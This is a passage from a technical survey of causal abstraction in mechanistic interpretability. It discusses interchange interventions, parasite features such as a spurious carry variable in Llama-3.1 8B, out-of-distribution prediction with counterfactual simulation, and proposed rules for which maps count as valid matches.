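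But without a swap, the "woman" sentence still gets "is", while the algorithm predicts "are". Swapping from "woman" into "woman" changes nothing, so it fails too, and the IIA over all four pairings drops to 75%. This match fails the definition for the same reason as the matches with untrained networks. Only someone who looked at swaps between the two classes and ignored ordinary runs would accept it.

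A linear map that is not a rotation can make the swap even harder to detect. If the first coordinate is still gender but the second is number plus half of gender, "man" has the coordinates (−2, 0) and "woman" has (2, 2). Copying the first coordinate from "woman" into "man" gives (2, 0). Converting back gives a gender of 2 and a number of 0 − 1 = −1. This is exactly the state for "women", so inspecting the hidden state alone could not reveal anything unusual.

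Such features include more than the subspace illusion, which Sutter, Yao and colleagues treat as a special case. The direction that separates the inputs may encode something the model uses for another purpose, such as gender, which it uses to choose pronouns, so it need not be disconnected from everything. The steering direction need not be dormant either, since it may set the number of the verb in ordinary sentences.

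### What the theorem requires

For any map made of weighted sums, a swap of a single coordinate has the form

h_new = h_base + ⟨r, h_source − h_base⟩ w.

The angle brackets denote the dot product. The swap reads along r and writes along w. In a rotation, r and w are the same unit vector. To turn a difference in gender into a change in number, a rotation has to use a diagonal direction between the two, and it transfers at most half of the difference. Other invertible linear maps can read along one direction, write along another, and amplify the difference. The only restriction is that ⟨r, w⟩ = 1.

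Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a linear map can link any two such directions under three assumptions:

1. Some direction steers the output. Beyond a positive threshold, the model gives one kind of answer, and beyond the corresponding negative threshold it gives the other.
2. Some direction separates the inputs into two classes, with a gap between them.
3. The classes are compact and far enough apart. A swap between classes must push the state past a steering threshold, while a swap within a class must not.

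The two directions may be at right angles and unrelated. To illustrate the third assumption, suppose one coordinate is within 0.1 of +2 for sums that carry and within 0.1 of −2 for sums that don't. A second coordinate is normally 0, but the model's answer rises by ten when it is above 1 and falls by ten when it is below −1. Let λ be the factor by which the map converts differences in the first coordinate into changes in the second. A swap between classes moves the second coordinate by at least 3.8λ, which must exceed 1 to change the answer. A swap within a class moves it by at most 0.2λ, which must stay below 1 to leave the answer unchanged. Any λ between about 0.27 and 5 meets both conditions.

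A second theorem covers rotations, but it requires stricter conditions because rotations cannot amplify differences. If the two classes in this example were at +0.4 and −0.4, a rotation could move the second coordinate by at most 0.4, while a linear map with λ = 3 could move it by 2.4.

Both theorems are missing an assumption, and hold if the algorithm also agrees with the model on ordinary inputs. The proofs show that a swap within a class leaves the model's answer unchanged, but that answer must also be correct under the algorithm's rule. In the worked example, "man" and "woman" meet the listed assumptions, yet the model's verb for "woman" is wrong under the absurd algorithm. The added assumption rules out this example but not the more worrying cases, in which a plausible algorithm gives all the right answers.

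### Gender and verbs in real models

In their experiments, Sutter, Yao and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the whole hidden state, then applies an invertible linear map to two of the new coordinates and leaves the rest unchanged. The swap replaces the first of those two coordinates.

The first task was the absurd one, with sentences such as "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter". They trained maps on 400 pairs of sentences for Pythia-1b, a model with a billion parameters, and tested them on 50 new pairs. Many verbs could follow each sentence, so they measured how far a swap shifted the odds between singular and plural verbs. The extended maps shifted the odds strongly in many layers. Plain rotations had some effect, but less consistently.

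Results on two other models show that the extra flexibility is not always needed. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best extended map multiplied the odds by about 17 and the best rotation by about 8. In GPT-2 medium, rotations did at least as well as extended maps, multiplying the odds by about 13 compared with 12. So limiting a search to rotations reduces the risk of parasite features but does not remove it.

These scores do not show that the models match the absurd algorithm. For pairs with the same gender, the training target was no change in the odds, whereas the algorithm produces a plural verb whenever the source is feminine. The experiment shows that a learned map can make gender control the verb. Because nobody would conclude from this that English models choose verbs by gender, Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a constructed feature benign.

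They found the same kind of control in Llama-3.1 8B with sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding. Overall, the sentiment is". They trained a map to make entertainment words lead to "positive" and food words to "negative", regardless of the adjectives. On nouns and adjectives not used in training, swaps between the two topics multiplied the odds of the intended answer over the other by about 37. Swaps within a topic also shifted the odds, by a factor of about four, so the map did not fully isolate the topic.

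### A carry that Llama may not use

The second main task, finding the carry in Llama-3.1 8B, is the one where a parasite feature could mislead a careful researcher. Rotations had failed at this task in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The algorithm gives correct answers, and Llama gets over 99% of two-digit sums right. Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained an extended map on 34,400 pairs. In one example, the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, which has no carry, so swapping in the source's carry value should change the answer from 91 to 81. At layer 20, swaps of a single coordinate produced the predicted answers with high accuracy on new pairs.

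By the usual standard, this would count as finding the carry where simpler maps had missed it. To check, they went point by point through the plane formed by the two coordinates that the map had singled out. At each point, they picked a prompt at random, set its two coordinates to that point and recorded how the answer changed. They plotted the results across the plane for the carry in layer 20, for gender and verbs in Pythia's layer 4, and for the ordinary agreement between a subject's number and its verb in layer 2.

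For ordinary agreement, the singular prompts lay in the region where the model outputs singular verbs, and the plural prompts lay in the region where it outputs plural verbs. The direction that separated the prompts could also steer the verb. In the other two planes, the prompts formed two clusters along one diagonal, both in a region where the answer did not change. To change the answer, the state had to move along the other diagonal. For the carry, moving one way along that diagonal added ten and moving the other way subtracted ten.

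This layout also suggests that the steering direction adds ten to any answer, which a carry variable would not do. The prompts were chosen at random, so a clean region of "plus ten" must include sums that already carry. In 27 + 64, for example, the carry is already 1, so setting it to 1 should leave the answer at 91. Moving the prompt into that region would give 101 instead.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues also removed both coordinates from the hidden state and let Llama continue. Its accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model. Removing random planes from the same layer gave an average accuracy of 99.12% over ten trials, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points. The drop is slightly larger than for a typical random plane, so the coordinates may contribute slightly. But 45 of the 100 possible pairs of final digits produce a carry, so a model that had lost its only record of the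 carry should make far more mistakes. Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that later layers can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the result is strong evidence, but not proof, that Llama does not depend on this plane.

They then kept the same layer and the same distinction between sums that carry and sums that don't, but trained maps to change the answer by other amounts. For every amount from 1 to 9, swaps succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. Each of these results fits an algorithm that is always right on ordinary sums. For an amount of 3, the algorithm would compute 88 for 27 + 64, store that there is a carry, and add 3 in its last step to get 91. Nobody thinks Llama adds this way. Since such scores also support these nine algorithms, they are little evidence that Llama uses the one taught in schools.

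Ordinary runs don't rule out the carry as they do the gender example, because Llama and the algorithm agree on them. The swaps also succeed on new sums, and the map is linear. Apart from the few swaps that fail, the carry therefore meets the definition with linear maps allowed, which makes that definition too permissive here. It requires a swap to change the output correctly, but it doesn't require the model to use the same connection when nobody intervenes.

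Adding that requirement explicitly is difficult because the definition of a parasite feature says that the two directions must be causally independent, a term that Sutter, Yao and colleagues leave informal. They think it is generally enough that the directions concern unrelated features of the data or that they do not interact in the model's computation. Gender and verb number are unrelated, so they meet the first condition. A carry and the tens digit are closely related, so judging the Llama match requires knowing how the model computes, which is what the match was supposed to reveal. The layout of the plane, the removal of the coordinates and the nine other amounts are together good evidence that this match is parasitic. Llama might still store a carry in a non-linear form or in another place.

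## Tests of whether a matched feature predicts behaviour on new inputs

The carry match in Llama passed swap tests on sums outside the training data, but these were ordinary two-digit sums like the ones in it. A harder test changes the inputs in ways the search for a match did not cover, such as using new names, typing errors or another language.

A matched feature can score well on interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) and still fail to predict behaviour on new inputs. IIA measures only the results of swaps on a chosen set of inputs, and the search keeps whichever map scores best on similar inputs. A high score therefore doesn't establish what the network will do without intervention on other inputs. Joshi and colleagues point out that an intervention may change refusal on the tested prompts without showing how the model will respond to a new jailbreak, a prompt written to get round its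 safeguards. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* gives a simple example of a wrong pairing that holds on every permitted input but fails on (1, 0).

### New names and new objects

Sutter and colleagues found perfect matches in untrained Pythia models, but their test sentences reused names, such as Juana and Kristi, from the sentences used to train the maps. They therefore repeated the experiment on the 410-million-parameter model with no names shared between the training and test sentences.

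On new names, even complex maps now failed in the untrained model, which could not do the task. In the fully trained model, the non-linear map still matched perfectly, and the linear map did reasonably well. The paper's main text mentions only the failure, which could wrongly suggest that non-linear maps never carry over to new names.

The map for the untrained model probably failed on new names because it had learned only which hidden states led to each name in its training data. A trained model can already produce either name in a sentence, so the map only has to change which one the model outputs. Testing on new names therefore showed that the untrained model matched without having a working mechanism. The test did not help to choose between the linear and non-linear accounts of the trained model, because both passed.

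Testing on new inputs doesn't always reveal a false match. In the equality task, almost every test object was new, but a non-linear map still did well in an untrained network.

Sutter and colleagues also tested networks whose algorithm they knew. The task has three pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the middle pair matches and at least one of the outer pairs does. One algorithm stores whether the middle pair matches and whether either outer pair does. Another stores whether the first and middle pairs both match, and whether the middle and last pairs both match. They used interchange intervention training to build one of these algorithms into each network's second layer. With linear maps, the built-in algorithm matched that layer perfectly, while the alternative scored about 0.75 in one network and 0.65 in the other. With non-linear maps, both algorithms matched almost perfectly on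 new swaps, so testing on fresh examples of the same kind could not reveal which algorithm the network had learned.

### Predicting which answers will be right

A match can also be useful for predicting what a network will do when nobody intervenes. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used matches to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly. They chose five tasks:

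- naming the person in a sentence whose name is not repeated
- judging whether a price lies between two limits
- naming the country a city is in
- answering multiple-choice exam questions
- obeying an instruction not to reveal knowledge of Harry Potter

For each task, one study took an algorithm from earlier research and used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find the algorithm's variables inside Llama on familiar prompts. It then changed details that should not affect how the task is done, such as replacing common American names with those of ancient Chinese poets or changing the currency sign. Llama's accuracy usually fell, in one case from 98% to 71%.

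Their main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the new input gives the variable a value that works in other contexts. Suppose a new sentence mentions Li Bai and then Du Fu, and Llama answers "Li Bai", the first name. The method has four steps:

1. Take a familiar sentence that Llama answers correctly, such as one about Anna and Tom.
2. Copy the variable for the position of the right name from the new sentence into the familiar one.
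3. Check whether Llama now answers "Anna", the first name in the familiar sentence.
4. Repeat with other familiar sentences and average the results.

In symbols, the method estimates

P(Y | V) = E_B[P(Y | V, B)],

where Y is the answer, V is the variable's value, and B is everything else in the hidden state. Averaging over B shows whether V produces the answer reliably or only with help from its surroundings.

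The other method, value probing, needs no swaps for a new input. A linear classifier is trained on familiar inputs to distinguish the variable's values, such as "first" and "second". If the classifier has low confidence about which value a new input has, the method predicts that the network will make an error.

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two common alternatives. One uses the probability Llama assigns to its own answer. The other trains a probe on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt to tell right answers from wrong ones. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. These are some of the results on changed inputs, using the best version of any method that had several.

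| Task and change | Llama's confidence | Probe at last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, new currency sign | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Names, Chinese poets | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Countries, prompt in another language | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Exam questions, misleading fifth option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter, longer passage | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Harry Potter, reworded prompt | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

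Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes tested, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. Value probing was less reliable. It scored 0.87 when the price questions contained typing errors, but only 0.61 with the Chinese names.

Scores on familiar inputs are a poor guide to performance on new ones. On ordinary price questions, the probe scored 0.96, higher than counterfactual simulation at 0.91. When the questions used a new currency sign, the probe's score fell to 0.63, while counterfactual simulation kept most of its accuracy.

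Another experiment made the inputs gradually harder. Before asking for a city's country, the prompt gave two example cities from a single country. With examples from Vietnam, Llama was right 89% of the time, and its confidence and counterfactual simulation predicted its errors equally well, both scoring 0.93. With examples from Suriname, Llama was right only 72% of the time. The score for confidence fell to 0.74, while counterfactual simulation still scored 0.93.

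### What the predictions are evidence for

These comparisons change two things at once, since counterfactual simulation differs from a probe in both its method and the part of the hidden state it uses. Huang and colleagues also trained the same kind of probe on different parts of the hidden state, which is a fairer test of whether the matched variables matter. Over the ten changes, probes on these variables averaged 0.78, and probes on the rest of the hidden state averaged 0.68. Probes on the matched variables scored higher in seven of the ten comparisons, but clearly lower when the task about names was reworded (0.67 against 0.75).

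Counterfactual simulation can also miss wrong answers. It compares the result of the swap with Llama's own answer, so it measures whether that answer came through the usual variable. If Llama associates a city with the wrong country and stores that country in the variable, the swap will reproduce the mistake and the score will be high. The good results on countries suggest that most of Llama's errors there did not arise this way.

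Predictions usually improved as IIA rose, but some parts of the earlier layers had a high IIA and still predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that Llama computes these parts correctly whether or not its final answer is right. They would prefer the candidate that predicts better when two candidates for a variable have a similar IIA. But a candidate that predicts errors poorly may still be an early part of the mechanism, if the errors arise later.

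The predictions support the matches as useful descriptions, but they do not show that no other algorithms fit. The algorithm for exam questions contains only the position of the right option and nothing about law or algebra, yet it still helped with prediction. Huang and colleagues did not test a match they knew to be false, so we can't tell from their results whether a parasite feature, for instance, would have predicted Llama's errors any worse.

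### Finding the inputs where a match holds

The bucketing method of Li and colleagues looks for groups of inputs on which a match holds:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Take every pair of inputs and swap the candidate part in both directions. Link the two inputs if both swaps have the effect that the algorithm predicts.
3. Look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs have a link. Finding the largest group exactly would take too long, so the search starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs in turn. It keeps adding whichever input leaves the group most densely linked.
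4. Set that group aside and search the remaining inputs.
5. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

In the "(o1 and o2) or o3" task, the candidate for the final answer had an IIA of about 0.78 but tracked only o3. We can work out which inputs it should link. Let o4 stand for "o1 and o2":

- If o4 is false in both inputs, the answer is simply o3. Copying o3 copies the answer, so both swaps succeed.
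- If o4 is true in both inputs, the answer is true whatever happens to o3, so both swaps succeed again.
- If o4 is true in only one input, both swaps succeed only when o3 is true in both. This happens a quarter of the time.

The largest group contains the three quarters of inputs for which o4 is false, and the second group contains the rest. The groups differ in the value of o4, the variable that the algorithm lacked.

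After adding o4, Li and colleagues repeated the process on an early, imperfect candidate for o4. They found a group in which o1 was always false, so they split o4 into o1 and o2. They concluded that the model follows the original formula rather than the equivalent "(o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3)". The good match for o4 supports this conclusion, but they reported searches only for the variables in the original formula. A search for "o1 or o3" would have tested the conclusion more directly.

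The method also worked on a task with a pretrained model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. Each prompt contained ten sentences like "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question like "Who filled the cup?" The proposed algorithm finds the position of the relevant sentence and looks up the name. Swapping the whole hidden state at the last token of layer 15 linked only 24% of the pairs. The best group consisted mostly of questions about the first three sentences and the last one. Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues had already found that this algorithm works well at the ends of the list and badly in the middle, but Li and colleagues' search found the pattern without having it specified in advance.

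Classifiers then selected new prompts on which the match should hold. A classifier that used only the position of the relevant sentence selected prompts with an IIA of 90%, and one that used features from a sparse autoencoder reached 98%. The model's hidden states therefore seem to contain information beyond position about which prompts the match holds on. But the new prompts came from the same template as the training data, so the experiment does not test whether the classifiers would work with different wording.

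The results on factual recall are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues used a version of distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a subspace that encodes the language spoken in a city and can be changed without altering facts such as the city's country and time zone. In Llama-3.1 8B, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for language was only 14.3% on new examples. Bucketing produced one group of English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. Li and colleagues took this to mean that the subspace had collapsed into a few coarse clusters of languages.

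But copying the language from one English-speaking city to another should leave the answer as "English". A swap that did nothing would score 100% in such a group, so the 98% is no evidence that the subspace carries language. The second group in the logic task has the same problem, because its answer is always true. A group is informative only if it includes swaps that should change the answer, as the group of sentence positions does.

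### Prediction as the mark of a good match

Geiger and colleagues argue that prediction separates good matches from contrived ones. Both kinds give control over the network, because every abstraction under translation does. Researchers observe only a small sample of what a system does, and most tasks have no precise boundary, so a good explanation should also help predict what the system does beyond that sample.

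One example is a child who solves the equality task with shapes and faces and can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If the child solves the task by comparing the objects within each pair and then comparing the results, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, we should conclude that B2 represented sameness only for a limited range of objects.

A match supports predictions about new inputs only if the network processes those inputs with the same algorithm. Geiger and colleagues think this is likely if the variables correspond to parts that are "native to how the system works", and unlikely if an elaborate map has imposed them. They cite Huang and colleagues' results as support, and tentatively suggest that this could justify preferring linear maps. They also point to evidence that networks learn compact solutions, and that general algorithms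 gradually replace memorised answers during training.

The argument works well against a lookup table, which has no entries for new inputs. It works less well against the circuit that never computes B2, although that circuit is their own example of a doubtful match. If the circuit receives arrows as ordinary values of A3 and A4, it will give the right answers, and the four-row table that recovers B1 and B2 from D1 and D2 will still work. The match then passes the test with arrows even though nothing in the circuit compares the second pair separately.

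Testing predictions on new inputs would reveal the problem with this match only if the researcher tried inputs that affected D1 and D2 differently. For example, if the circuit received arrows in the first pair, D1 might compute the wrong value for them while D2 still computed the right final answer. B1 would then be wrong, and counterfactual simulation would predict an error, but the circuit would answer correctly because nothing reads D1.

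A failed prediction is also ambiguous, because the match may have been contrived or the network may use the algorithm only on familiar inputs. For example, one of the networks trained to follow an algorithm for handwritten digits matched it on the training images but not on the test images. This failure does not show that the match on the training images was contrived.

Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that a good explanation depends on what its users want to know, and that the right restrictions on maps may differ between brains and artificial networks. This leaves the researcher to decide which new inputs matter. A currency sign seems irrelevant to comparing prices because of how we understand the task. Someone who defines the task differently may reach another conclusion about the same match.

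Tests should also compare predictions based on a match with predictions made without looking inside the network. In *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior in the Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents tools for reading a model's activations. The agents had to predict how edits to a prompt would change the model's behaviour, and did no better than agents that had only read the transcript. This study did not test causal abstraction, and Huang and colleagues' matches did beat methods that ignored them. But if a match allows no better predictions than a careful reader of the transcript could make, those predictions give little reason to think that the match identifies the right parts of the network.

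## Rules proposed for what should count as a match

Good predictions can support a match, but they don't determine which maps a researcher may use to find one. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) uses "structural properties" for the rules about which maps are permissible, and separately measures how far a permitted map falls short of a perfect match. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures only this shortfall. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which describes a statistical method for testing proposed explanations, likewise treats the translation between interventions as part of the explanation under test. Researchers have proposed several rules for restricting these translations, and each excludes some false matches but has a drawback.

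### Permitting only linear maps

The most common rule allows only linear maps, or only rotations. Geiger and colleagues tentatively defend it because simple maps may predict better, and Sutter and colleagues recommend it when there is independent reason to expect a linear code. The rule excludes the lookup table and the circuit that never computes B2. It still allows parasite features, and it can miss variables that a network stores non-linearly.

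Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, measured what the rule can miss. They trained recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and keep what they have read in a single hidden state, to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols. There were 30 possible symbols. Using a version of distributed alignment search (DAS), they looked for a separate subspace for each position in the sequence, and then for each pair of neighbouring positions. Neither search worked in the smallest networks, so they tested the "onion" code, in which a symbol's position determines the size of its vector. To change the symbol at position j from a to b, they computed

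h_new = h + s_j(e_b − e_a),

where e_a and e_b are learned vectors for the two symbols and s_j is the scale for that position. The table shows how often each intervention worked.

| Neurons in the hidden state | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each symbol | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Subspace for each pair | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion code | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

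The network with 64 neurons repeated 97% of sequences perfectly, so it clearly remembered the symbols, but a researcher who permitted only rotations would have found no trace of them. DAS succeeded on small networks of a slightly different design, so the search probably does not simply fail on small networks. In the largest network, both the linear subspaces and the onion code passed, so the onion code's success there does not show that the network lacks linear subspaces.

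A non-linear map does not have to be very flexible. With 64 neurons, the vectors for 30 symbols contain 1,920 numbers, fewer than the 2,016 free parameters in a rotation of the same hidden state. Csordás and colleagues had a specific hypothesis about the code, so they could test it without searching through every invertible function. A ban on non-linear maps would exclude their test along with the lookup table.

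Circular features are weaker evidence against the rule. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped similar sparse autoencoder features and found weekdays and months arranged in circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they moved the starting day or month to another place on its circle and replaced the rest of that token's hidden state with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping the whole hidden state.

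Rotations can isolate circular features, and Engels and colleagues agree that their features are linear in this sense. The circles are evidence against a stricter rule that gives every feature a single direction. For example, March and September fall on the same point when projected onto a line through December and June, so a search limited to one dimension would confuse them.

Finding a circle also does not establish its causal role. GPT-2 has a circle of weekdays, yet it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly. In Llama-3.1 8B, swaps could already control the answer after layer 18, but Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

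### Charging for complexity

Instead of banning complex maps, a researcher can ask whether their extra accuracy is worth the extra complexity. The debate about probes produced several ways to do this, which Sutter and colleagues recount:

- John Hewitt and Percy Liang used control tasks, in which each word gets an arbitrary label. A probe that learns these labels as easily as real grammatical ones is probably memorising.
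- Tiago Pimentel and colleagues reported the best accuracy at each level of complexity, without choosing a level.
- Elena Voita and Ivan Titov counted the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. A complex probe increases the count.

Pimentel and colleagues had also argued for using the most accurate probe available, since a weaker one underestimates the information in the hidden state. These proposals suit different questions. There is no reason to limit the probe if we want to know whether information is present, but to know whether the network can use it, we need some idea of what its later layers can compute. Probing researchers never agreed on one standard, and the problem carries over to causal abstraction.

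Control tasks transfer most easily. A researcher repeats the search with a target that nobody believes the network computes. In the work on Llama's carry, the nine amounts other than the usual change of ten were controls of this kind. The lowest-scoring of them was only 3.4 points short of a perfect score, so the change of ten could not have beaten any of them by more than that. Running the search on an untrained network can reveal a different problem, which is that the map does the task itself.

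Neither control would reject the circuit without B2. A penalty on complexity would not exclude it either, because its four-row map is too simple. Such a penalty could also count against a correct description, because a network may use a complicated code.

### Requiring necessity

A successful swap shows that changing a part can change the output, but the network may not need that part. Joshi and colleagues object when researchers call such a part "the mechanism", since other parts may be able to produce the same behaviour. They endorse Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda's recommendation to test in both directions. An experimenter copies a state from a run with the right answer into one with a wrong answer to see whether this restores the right answer, then makes the reverse swap to see whether the right answer is lost.

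Requiring a matched part to be necessary counts against Llama's apparent carry, since removing the plane that held it barely affected addition. But this rule can also reject parts the network uses, if a backup can take over. Hu and colleagues describe this problem in mice preparing a movement. When experimenters briefly silenced the motor area in one hemisphere, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced it in both, activity did not recover before the end of the waiting period. Silencing one side at a time would suggest that the mouse needs neither. To avoid this mistake, researchers have to remove parts in combination, and twenty candidate parts have more than a million combinations.

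Requiring necessity does not exclude the relayed pair. If A1 and A2 reach later layers only through those two neurons, removing the neurons ruins the network's answers. The circuit without B2 also meets the requirement, since fixing its re-described B1 at 0 makes some of its answers wrong.

### Separating and steering along the same direction

Sutter, Yao and colleagues used a more specific check for parasite features. In a genuine match, the direction that separates the inputs can also steer the output. This rule needs careful wording, because the diagonal between gender and number also separated the inputs and steered the output.

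The check works if we first remove the part of the diagonal that has no effect on the verb. This leaves the direction for number, which steers the verb. "Man" and "woman" both have the value +1 along this direction, so it does not separate them and the match fails. "Man" and "women" have the values +1 and −1, so grammatical number passes the check.

The result depends on which examples are tested. If every masculine subject in the test were singular and every feminine subject plural, grammatical number would separate the genders and the false match would pass. The check is also hard to apply in a deep network, where a direction may affect the output on some inputs and not others. Sutter, Yao and colleagues note that the directions behind a parasite feature do not have to be at right angles, so some overlap between them does not prove that a feature is genuine.

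### Stating the inputs

A more modest rule requires researchers to say which inputs a match covers. Joshi and colleagues defend it because a finding from one set of prompts often fails on another. They report, for example, that some changes to a model's stored facts disappear when someone paraphrases the question.

The rule excludes exaggerated claims, but it rules out very few matches. A researcher can satisfy it by claiming a match only for the inputs on which the swaps happened to work. The group of English-speaking cities got its high score this way. To prevent this, the researcher has to describe the inputs without referring to the results of the swaps, and include cases in which the answer should change. Even then, a researcher using the rule cannot tell which of two inputs a network uses if the two are always equal.

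### Identifiability and fixed blocks

Joshi and colleagues would go further and require researchers to state which explanations their evidence cannot distinguish. They call these explanations an equivalence class, and something is identifiable only if it is the same in every explanation in the class. For example, if sentiment changes whenever topic does in a set of texts, no analysis of those texts can recover the two as separate variables, however well it scores.

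For the layer with fifteen matching algorithms, a researcher could then claim only what all fifteen have in common, not that the layer stores B1. This is a strong safeguard, but to apply it the researcher must know the other fourteen algorithms. Mathematicians have proved which variables can be recovered under particular assumptions about the data, but researchers seldom know whether a trained language model meets those assumptions.

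Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, approached the problem from the other end. They assumed that a correct match already exists and asked how far someone can re-describe the network without losing it. In their setting, the network's variables form blocks, and each high-level variable is paired with one whole block. They proved that a re-description is guaranteed to preserve every constructive abstraction built on those blocks only if it does two things:

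1. It re-describes each block separately, using any invertible function.
2. It then does no more than rearrange the coordinates, and each high-level variable stays paired with its own block's coordinates wherever they move.

Any other re-description breaks at least one such abstraction. For example, suppose two variables, x1 and x2, can each be 0 or 1. If we keep x2 but replace x1 with y1, which is 1 if x1 and x2 differ, then setting x1 to 0 means copying x2 into y1, so the intervention no longer gives y1 a fixed value. Recovering x1 also requires both y1 and x2.

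Apart from its labels, this is the re-description we used to find B2 in the circuit with D1 and D2. If we permit only re-descriptions that keep D1 and D2 as separate blocks, the circuit no longer counts as implementing the equality algorithm. Fixing the blocks also excludes the lookup table, which depends on dividing a layer in a new way.

The theorem does not specify how to choose the blocks. If every neuron is its own block, the rule forbids DAS's rotations and wrongly rejects the small network that stores its two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. A map that mixes blocks can also be harmless. Suppose A1 and A2 form one block, A3 and A4 form another, and the algorithm stores only whether the two values in each block are equal. Flipping both A1 and A2 whenever A3 is 1 mixes the blocks, but it never changes whether A1 equals A2, so the match with this algorithm still holds.

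Zaghw and colleagues illustrated the theorem with small autoencoders trained on artificial data with known factors. Five of the eleven networks reconstructed the data accurately enough to use. They could take an edit to one factor designed in one of these five and translate it into each of the other four. The normalised error was at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for reconstructing the data without an edit. But they had labels for the factors and had built the networks to suit the data. They list finding the blocks and the match as an open problem.

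### Comparing one network with another

It may be easier to show that two networks work in the same way than to say how either works. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call this shared way of working interpretive equivalence. Their test has four steps:

1. Make variants of each network by altering parts that do not matter for the task. The variants should then work in the same way as the original.
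2. Measure how closely a linear transformation can turn one variant's hidden states into those of another variant of the same network. Do the same with a variant of the other network.
3. Record 1 if the variant of the same network is at least as close, and 0 otherwise. Repeat the comparison starting from the other network.
4. Run n such trials, add up the results to get s, and compute the score 1 − |s/n − 1|.

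If the two networks' variants are indistinguishable, each comparison is about as likely to give 1 as 0. Each trial then adds 1 to s on average, and the score is close to 1. If variants of the same network are always closer, s is 2n and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tried this on six known methods for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the methods sort the list and two count its entries. They made 100 networks for each method using Gupta and colleagues' technique. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting methods but 0.01 between sorting and counting. For sentences like the one about Mary and John, the average was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Earlier studies had also found different circuits in the two families.

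The test avoids having to choose an algorithm, but it again assumes a linear code. A small recurrent network with an onion code and a large one with separate subspaces might repeat a sequence using the same high-level steps and still get a low score. Making the variants also requires knowing which parts matter. A high score also cannot show which of several matching algorithms is the right description, because both networks may have the same ambiguity.

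Hu and colleagues recommend comparing networks at several levels, because a description may be stable at one level but not another. They cite work in which models of different sizes used similar algorithms but different components. In another study, individual sparse autoencoder features changed between training runs while the subspaces they occupied stayed much the same.

### Whether the rules should depend on the purpose

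The table applies the rules for a single network to four doubtful matches.

| Rule | Lookup table | Relayed pair as B1 | Circuit without B2 | Carry in Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear maps only | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| Controls and a penalty for complexity | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Necessity | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Stated inputs | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
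| Blocks fixed in advance | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | Depends on the blocks |

None of these rules rejects the relayed pair. Most of them limit how a researcher may divide or re-describe a hidden state, but rejecting the pair requires a rule about how to group the state's values. A researcher could search inside the candidate for a more specific variable, as Geiger and colleagues did when they found two separate words in BERT's supposed relation between words. If part of the candidate carries A1 alone, the network has probably not finished comparing A1 with A2.

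Whether to impose that rule depends on the researcher's goal, since it makes no difference to someone who only wants to control BERT's answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue more generally, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, that the best explanation depends on the concepts a person already has and on what that person wants to do. A rough account may be enough to steer a model, but guaranteeing safety requires a much more precise one. They endorse Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only at some chosen scale of precision, and add that the measure of precision is also a choice.

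Neel Nanda and colleagues would judge interpretability research more practically, by whether it succeeds on test tasks chosen to resemble the real goal.

Joshi and colleagues think this puts too much trust in the test tasks. Success on a task is evidence about the goal only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the test but fail later. They want researchers to specify in every study what they are trying to measure, which interventions they permit and which explanations they cannot distinguish. Otherwise, "feature" and "mechanism" can mean something different in each paper. They examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that readers could take about half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supported. They acknowledge that this figure depends on how one reads ordinary verbs such as "encodes", which they counted as a word that can suggest a strong causal claim.

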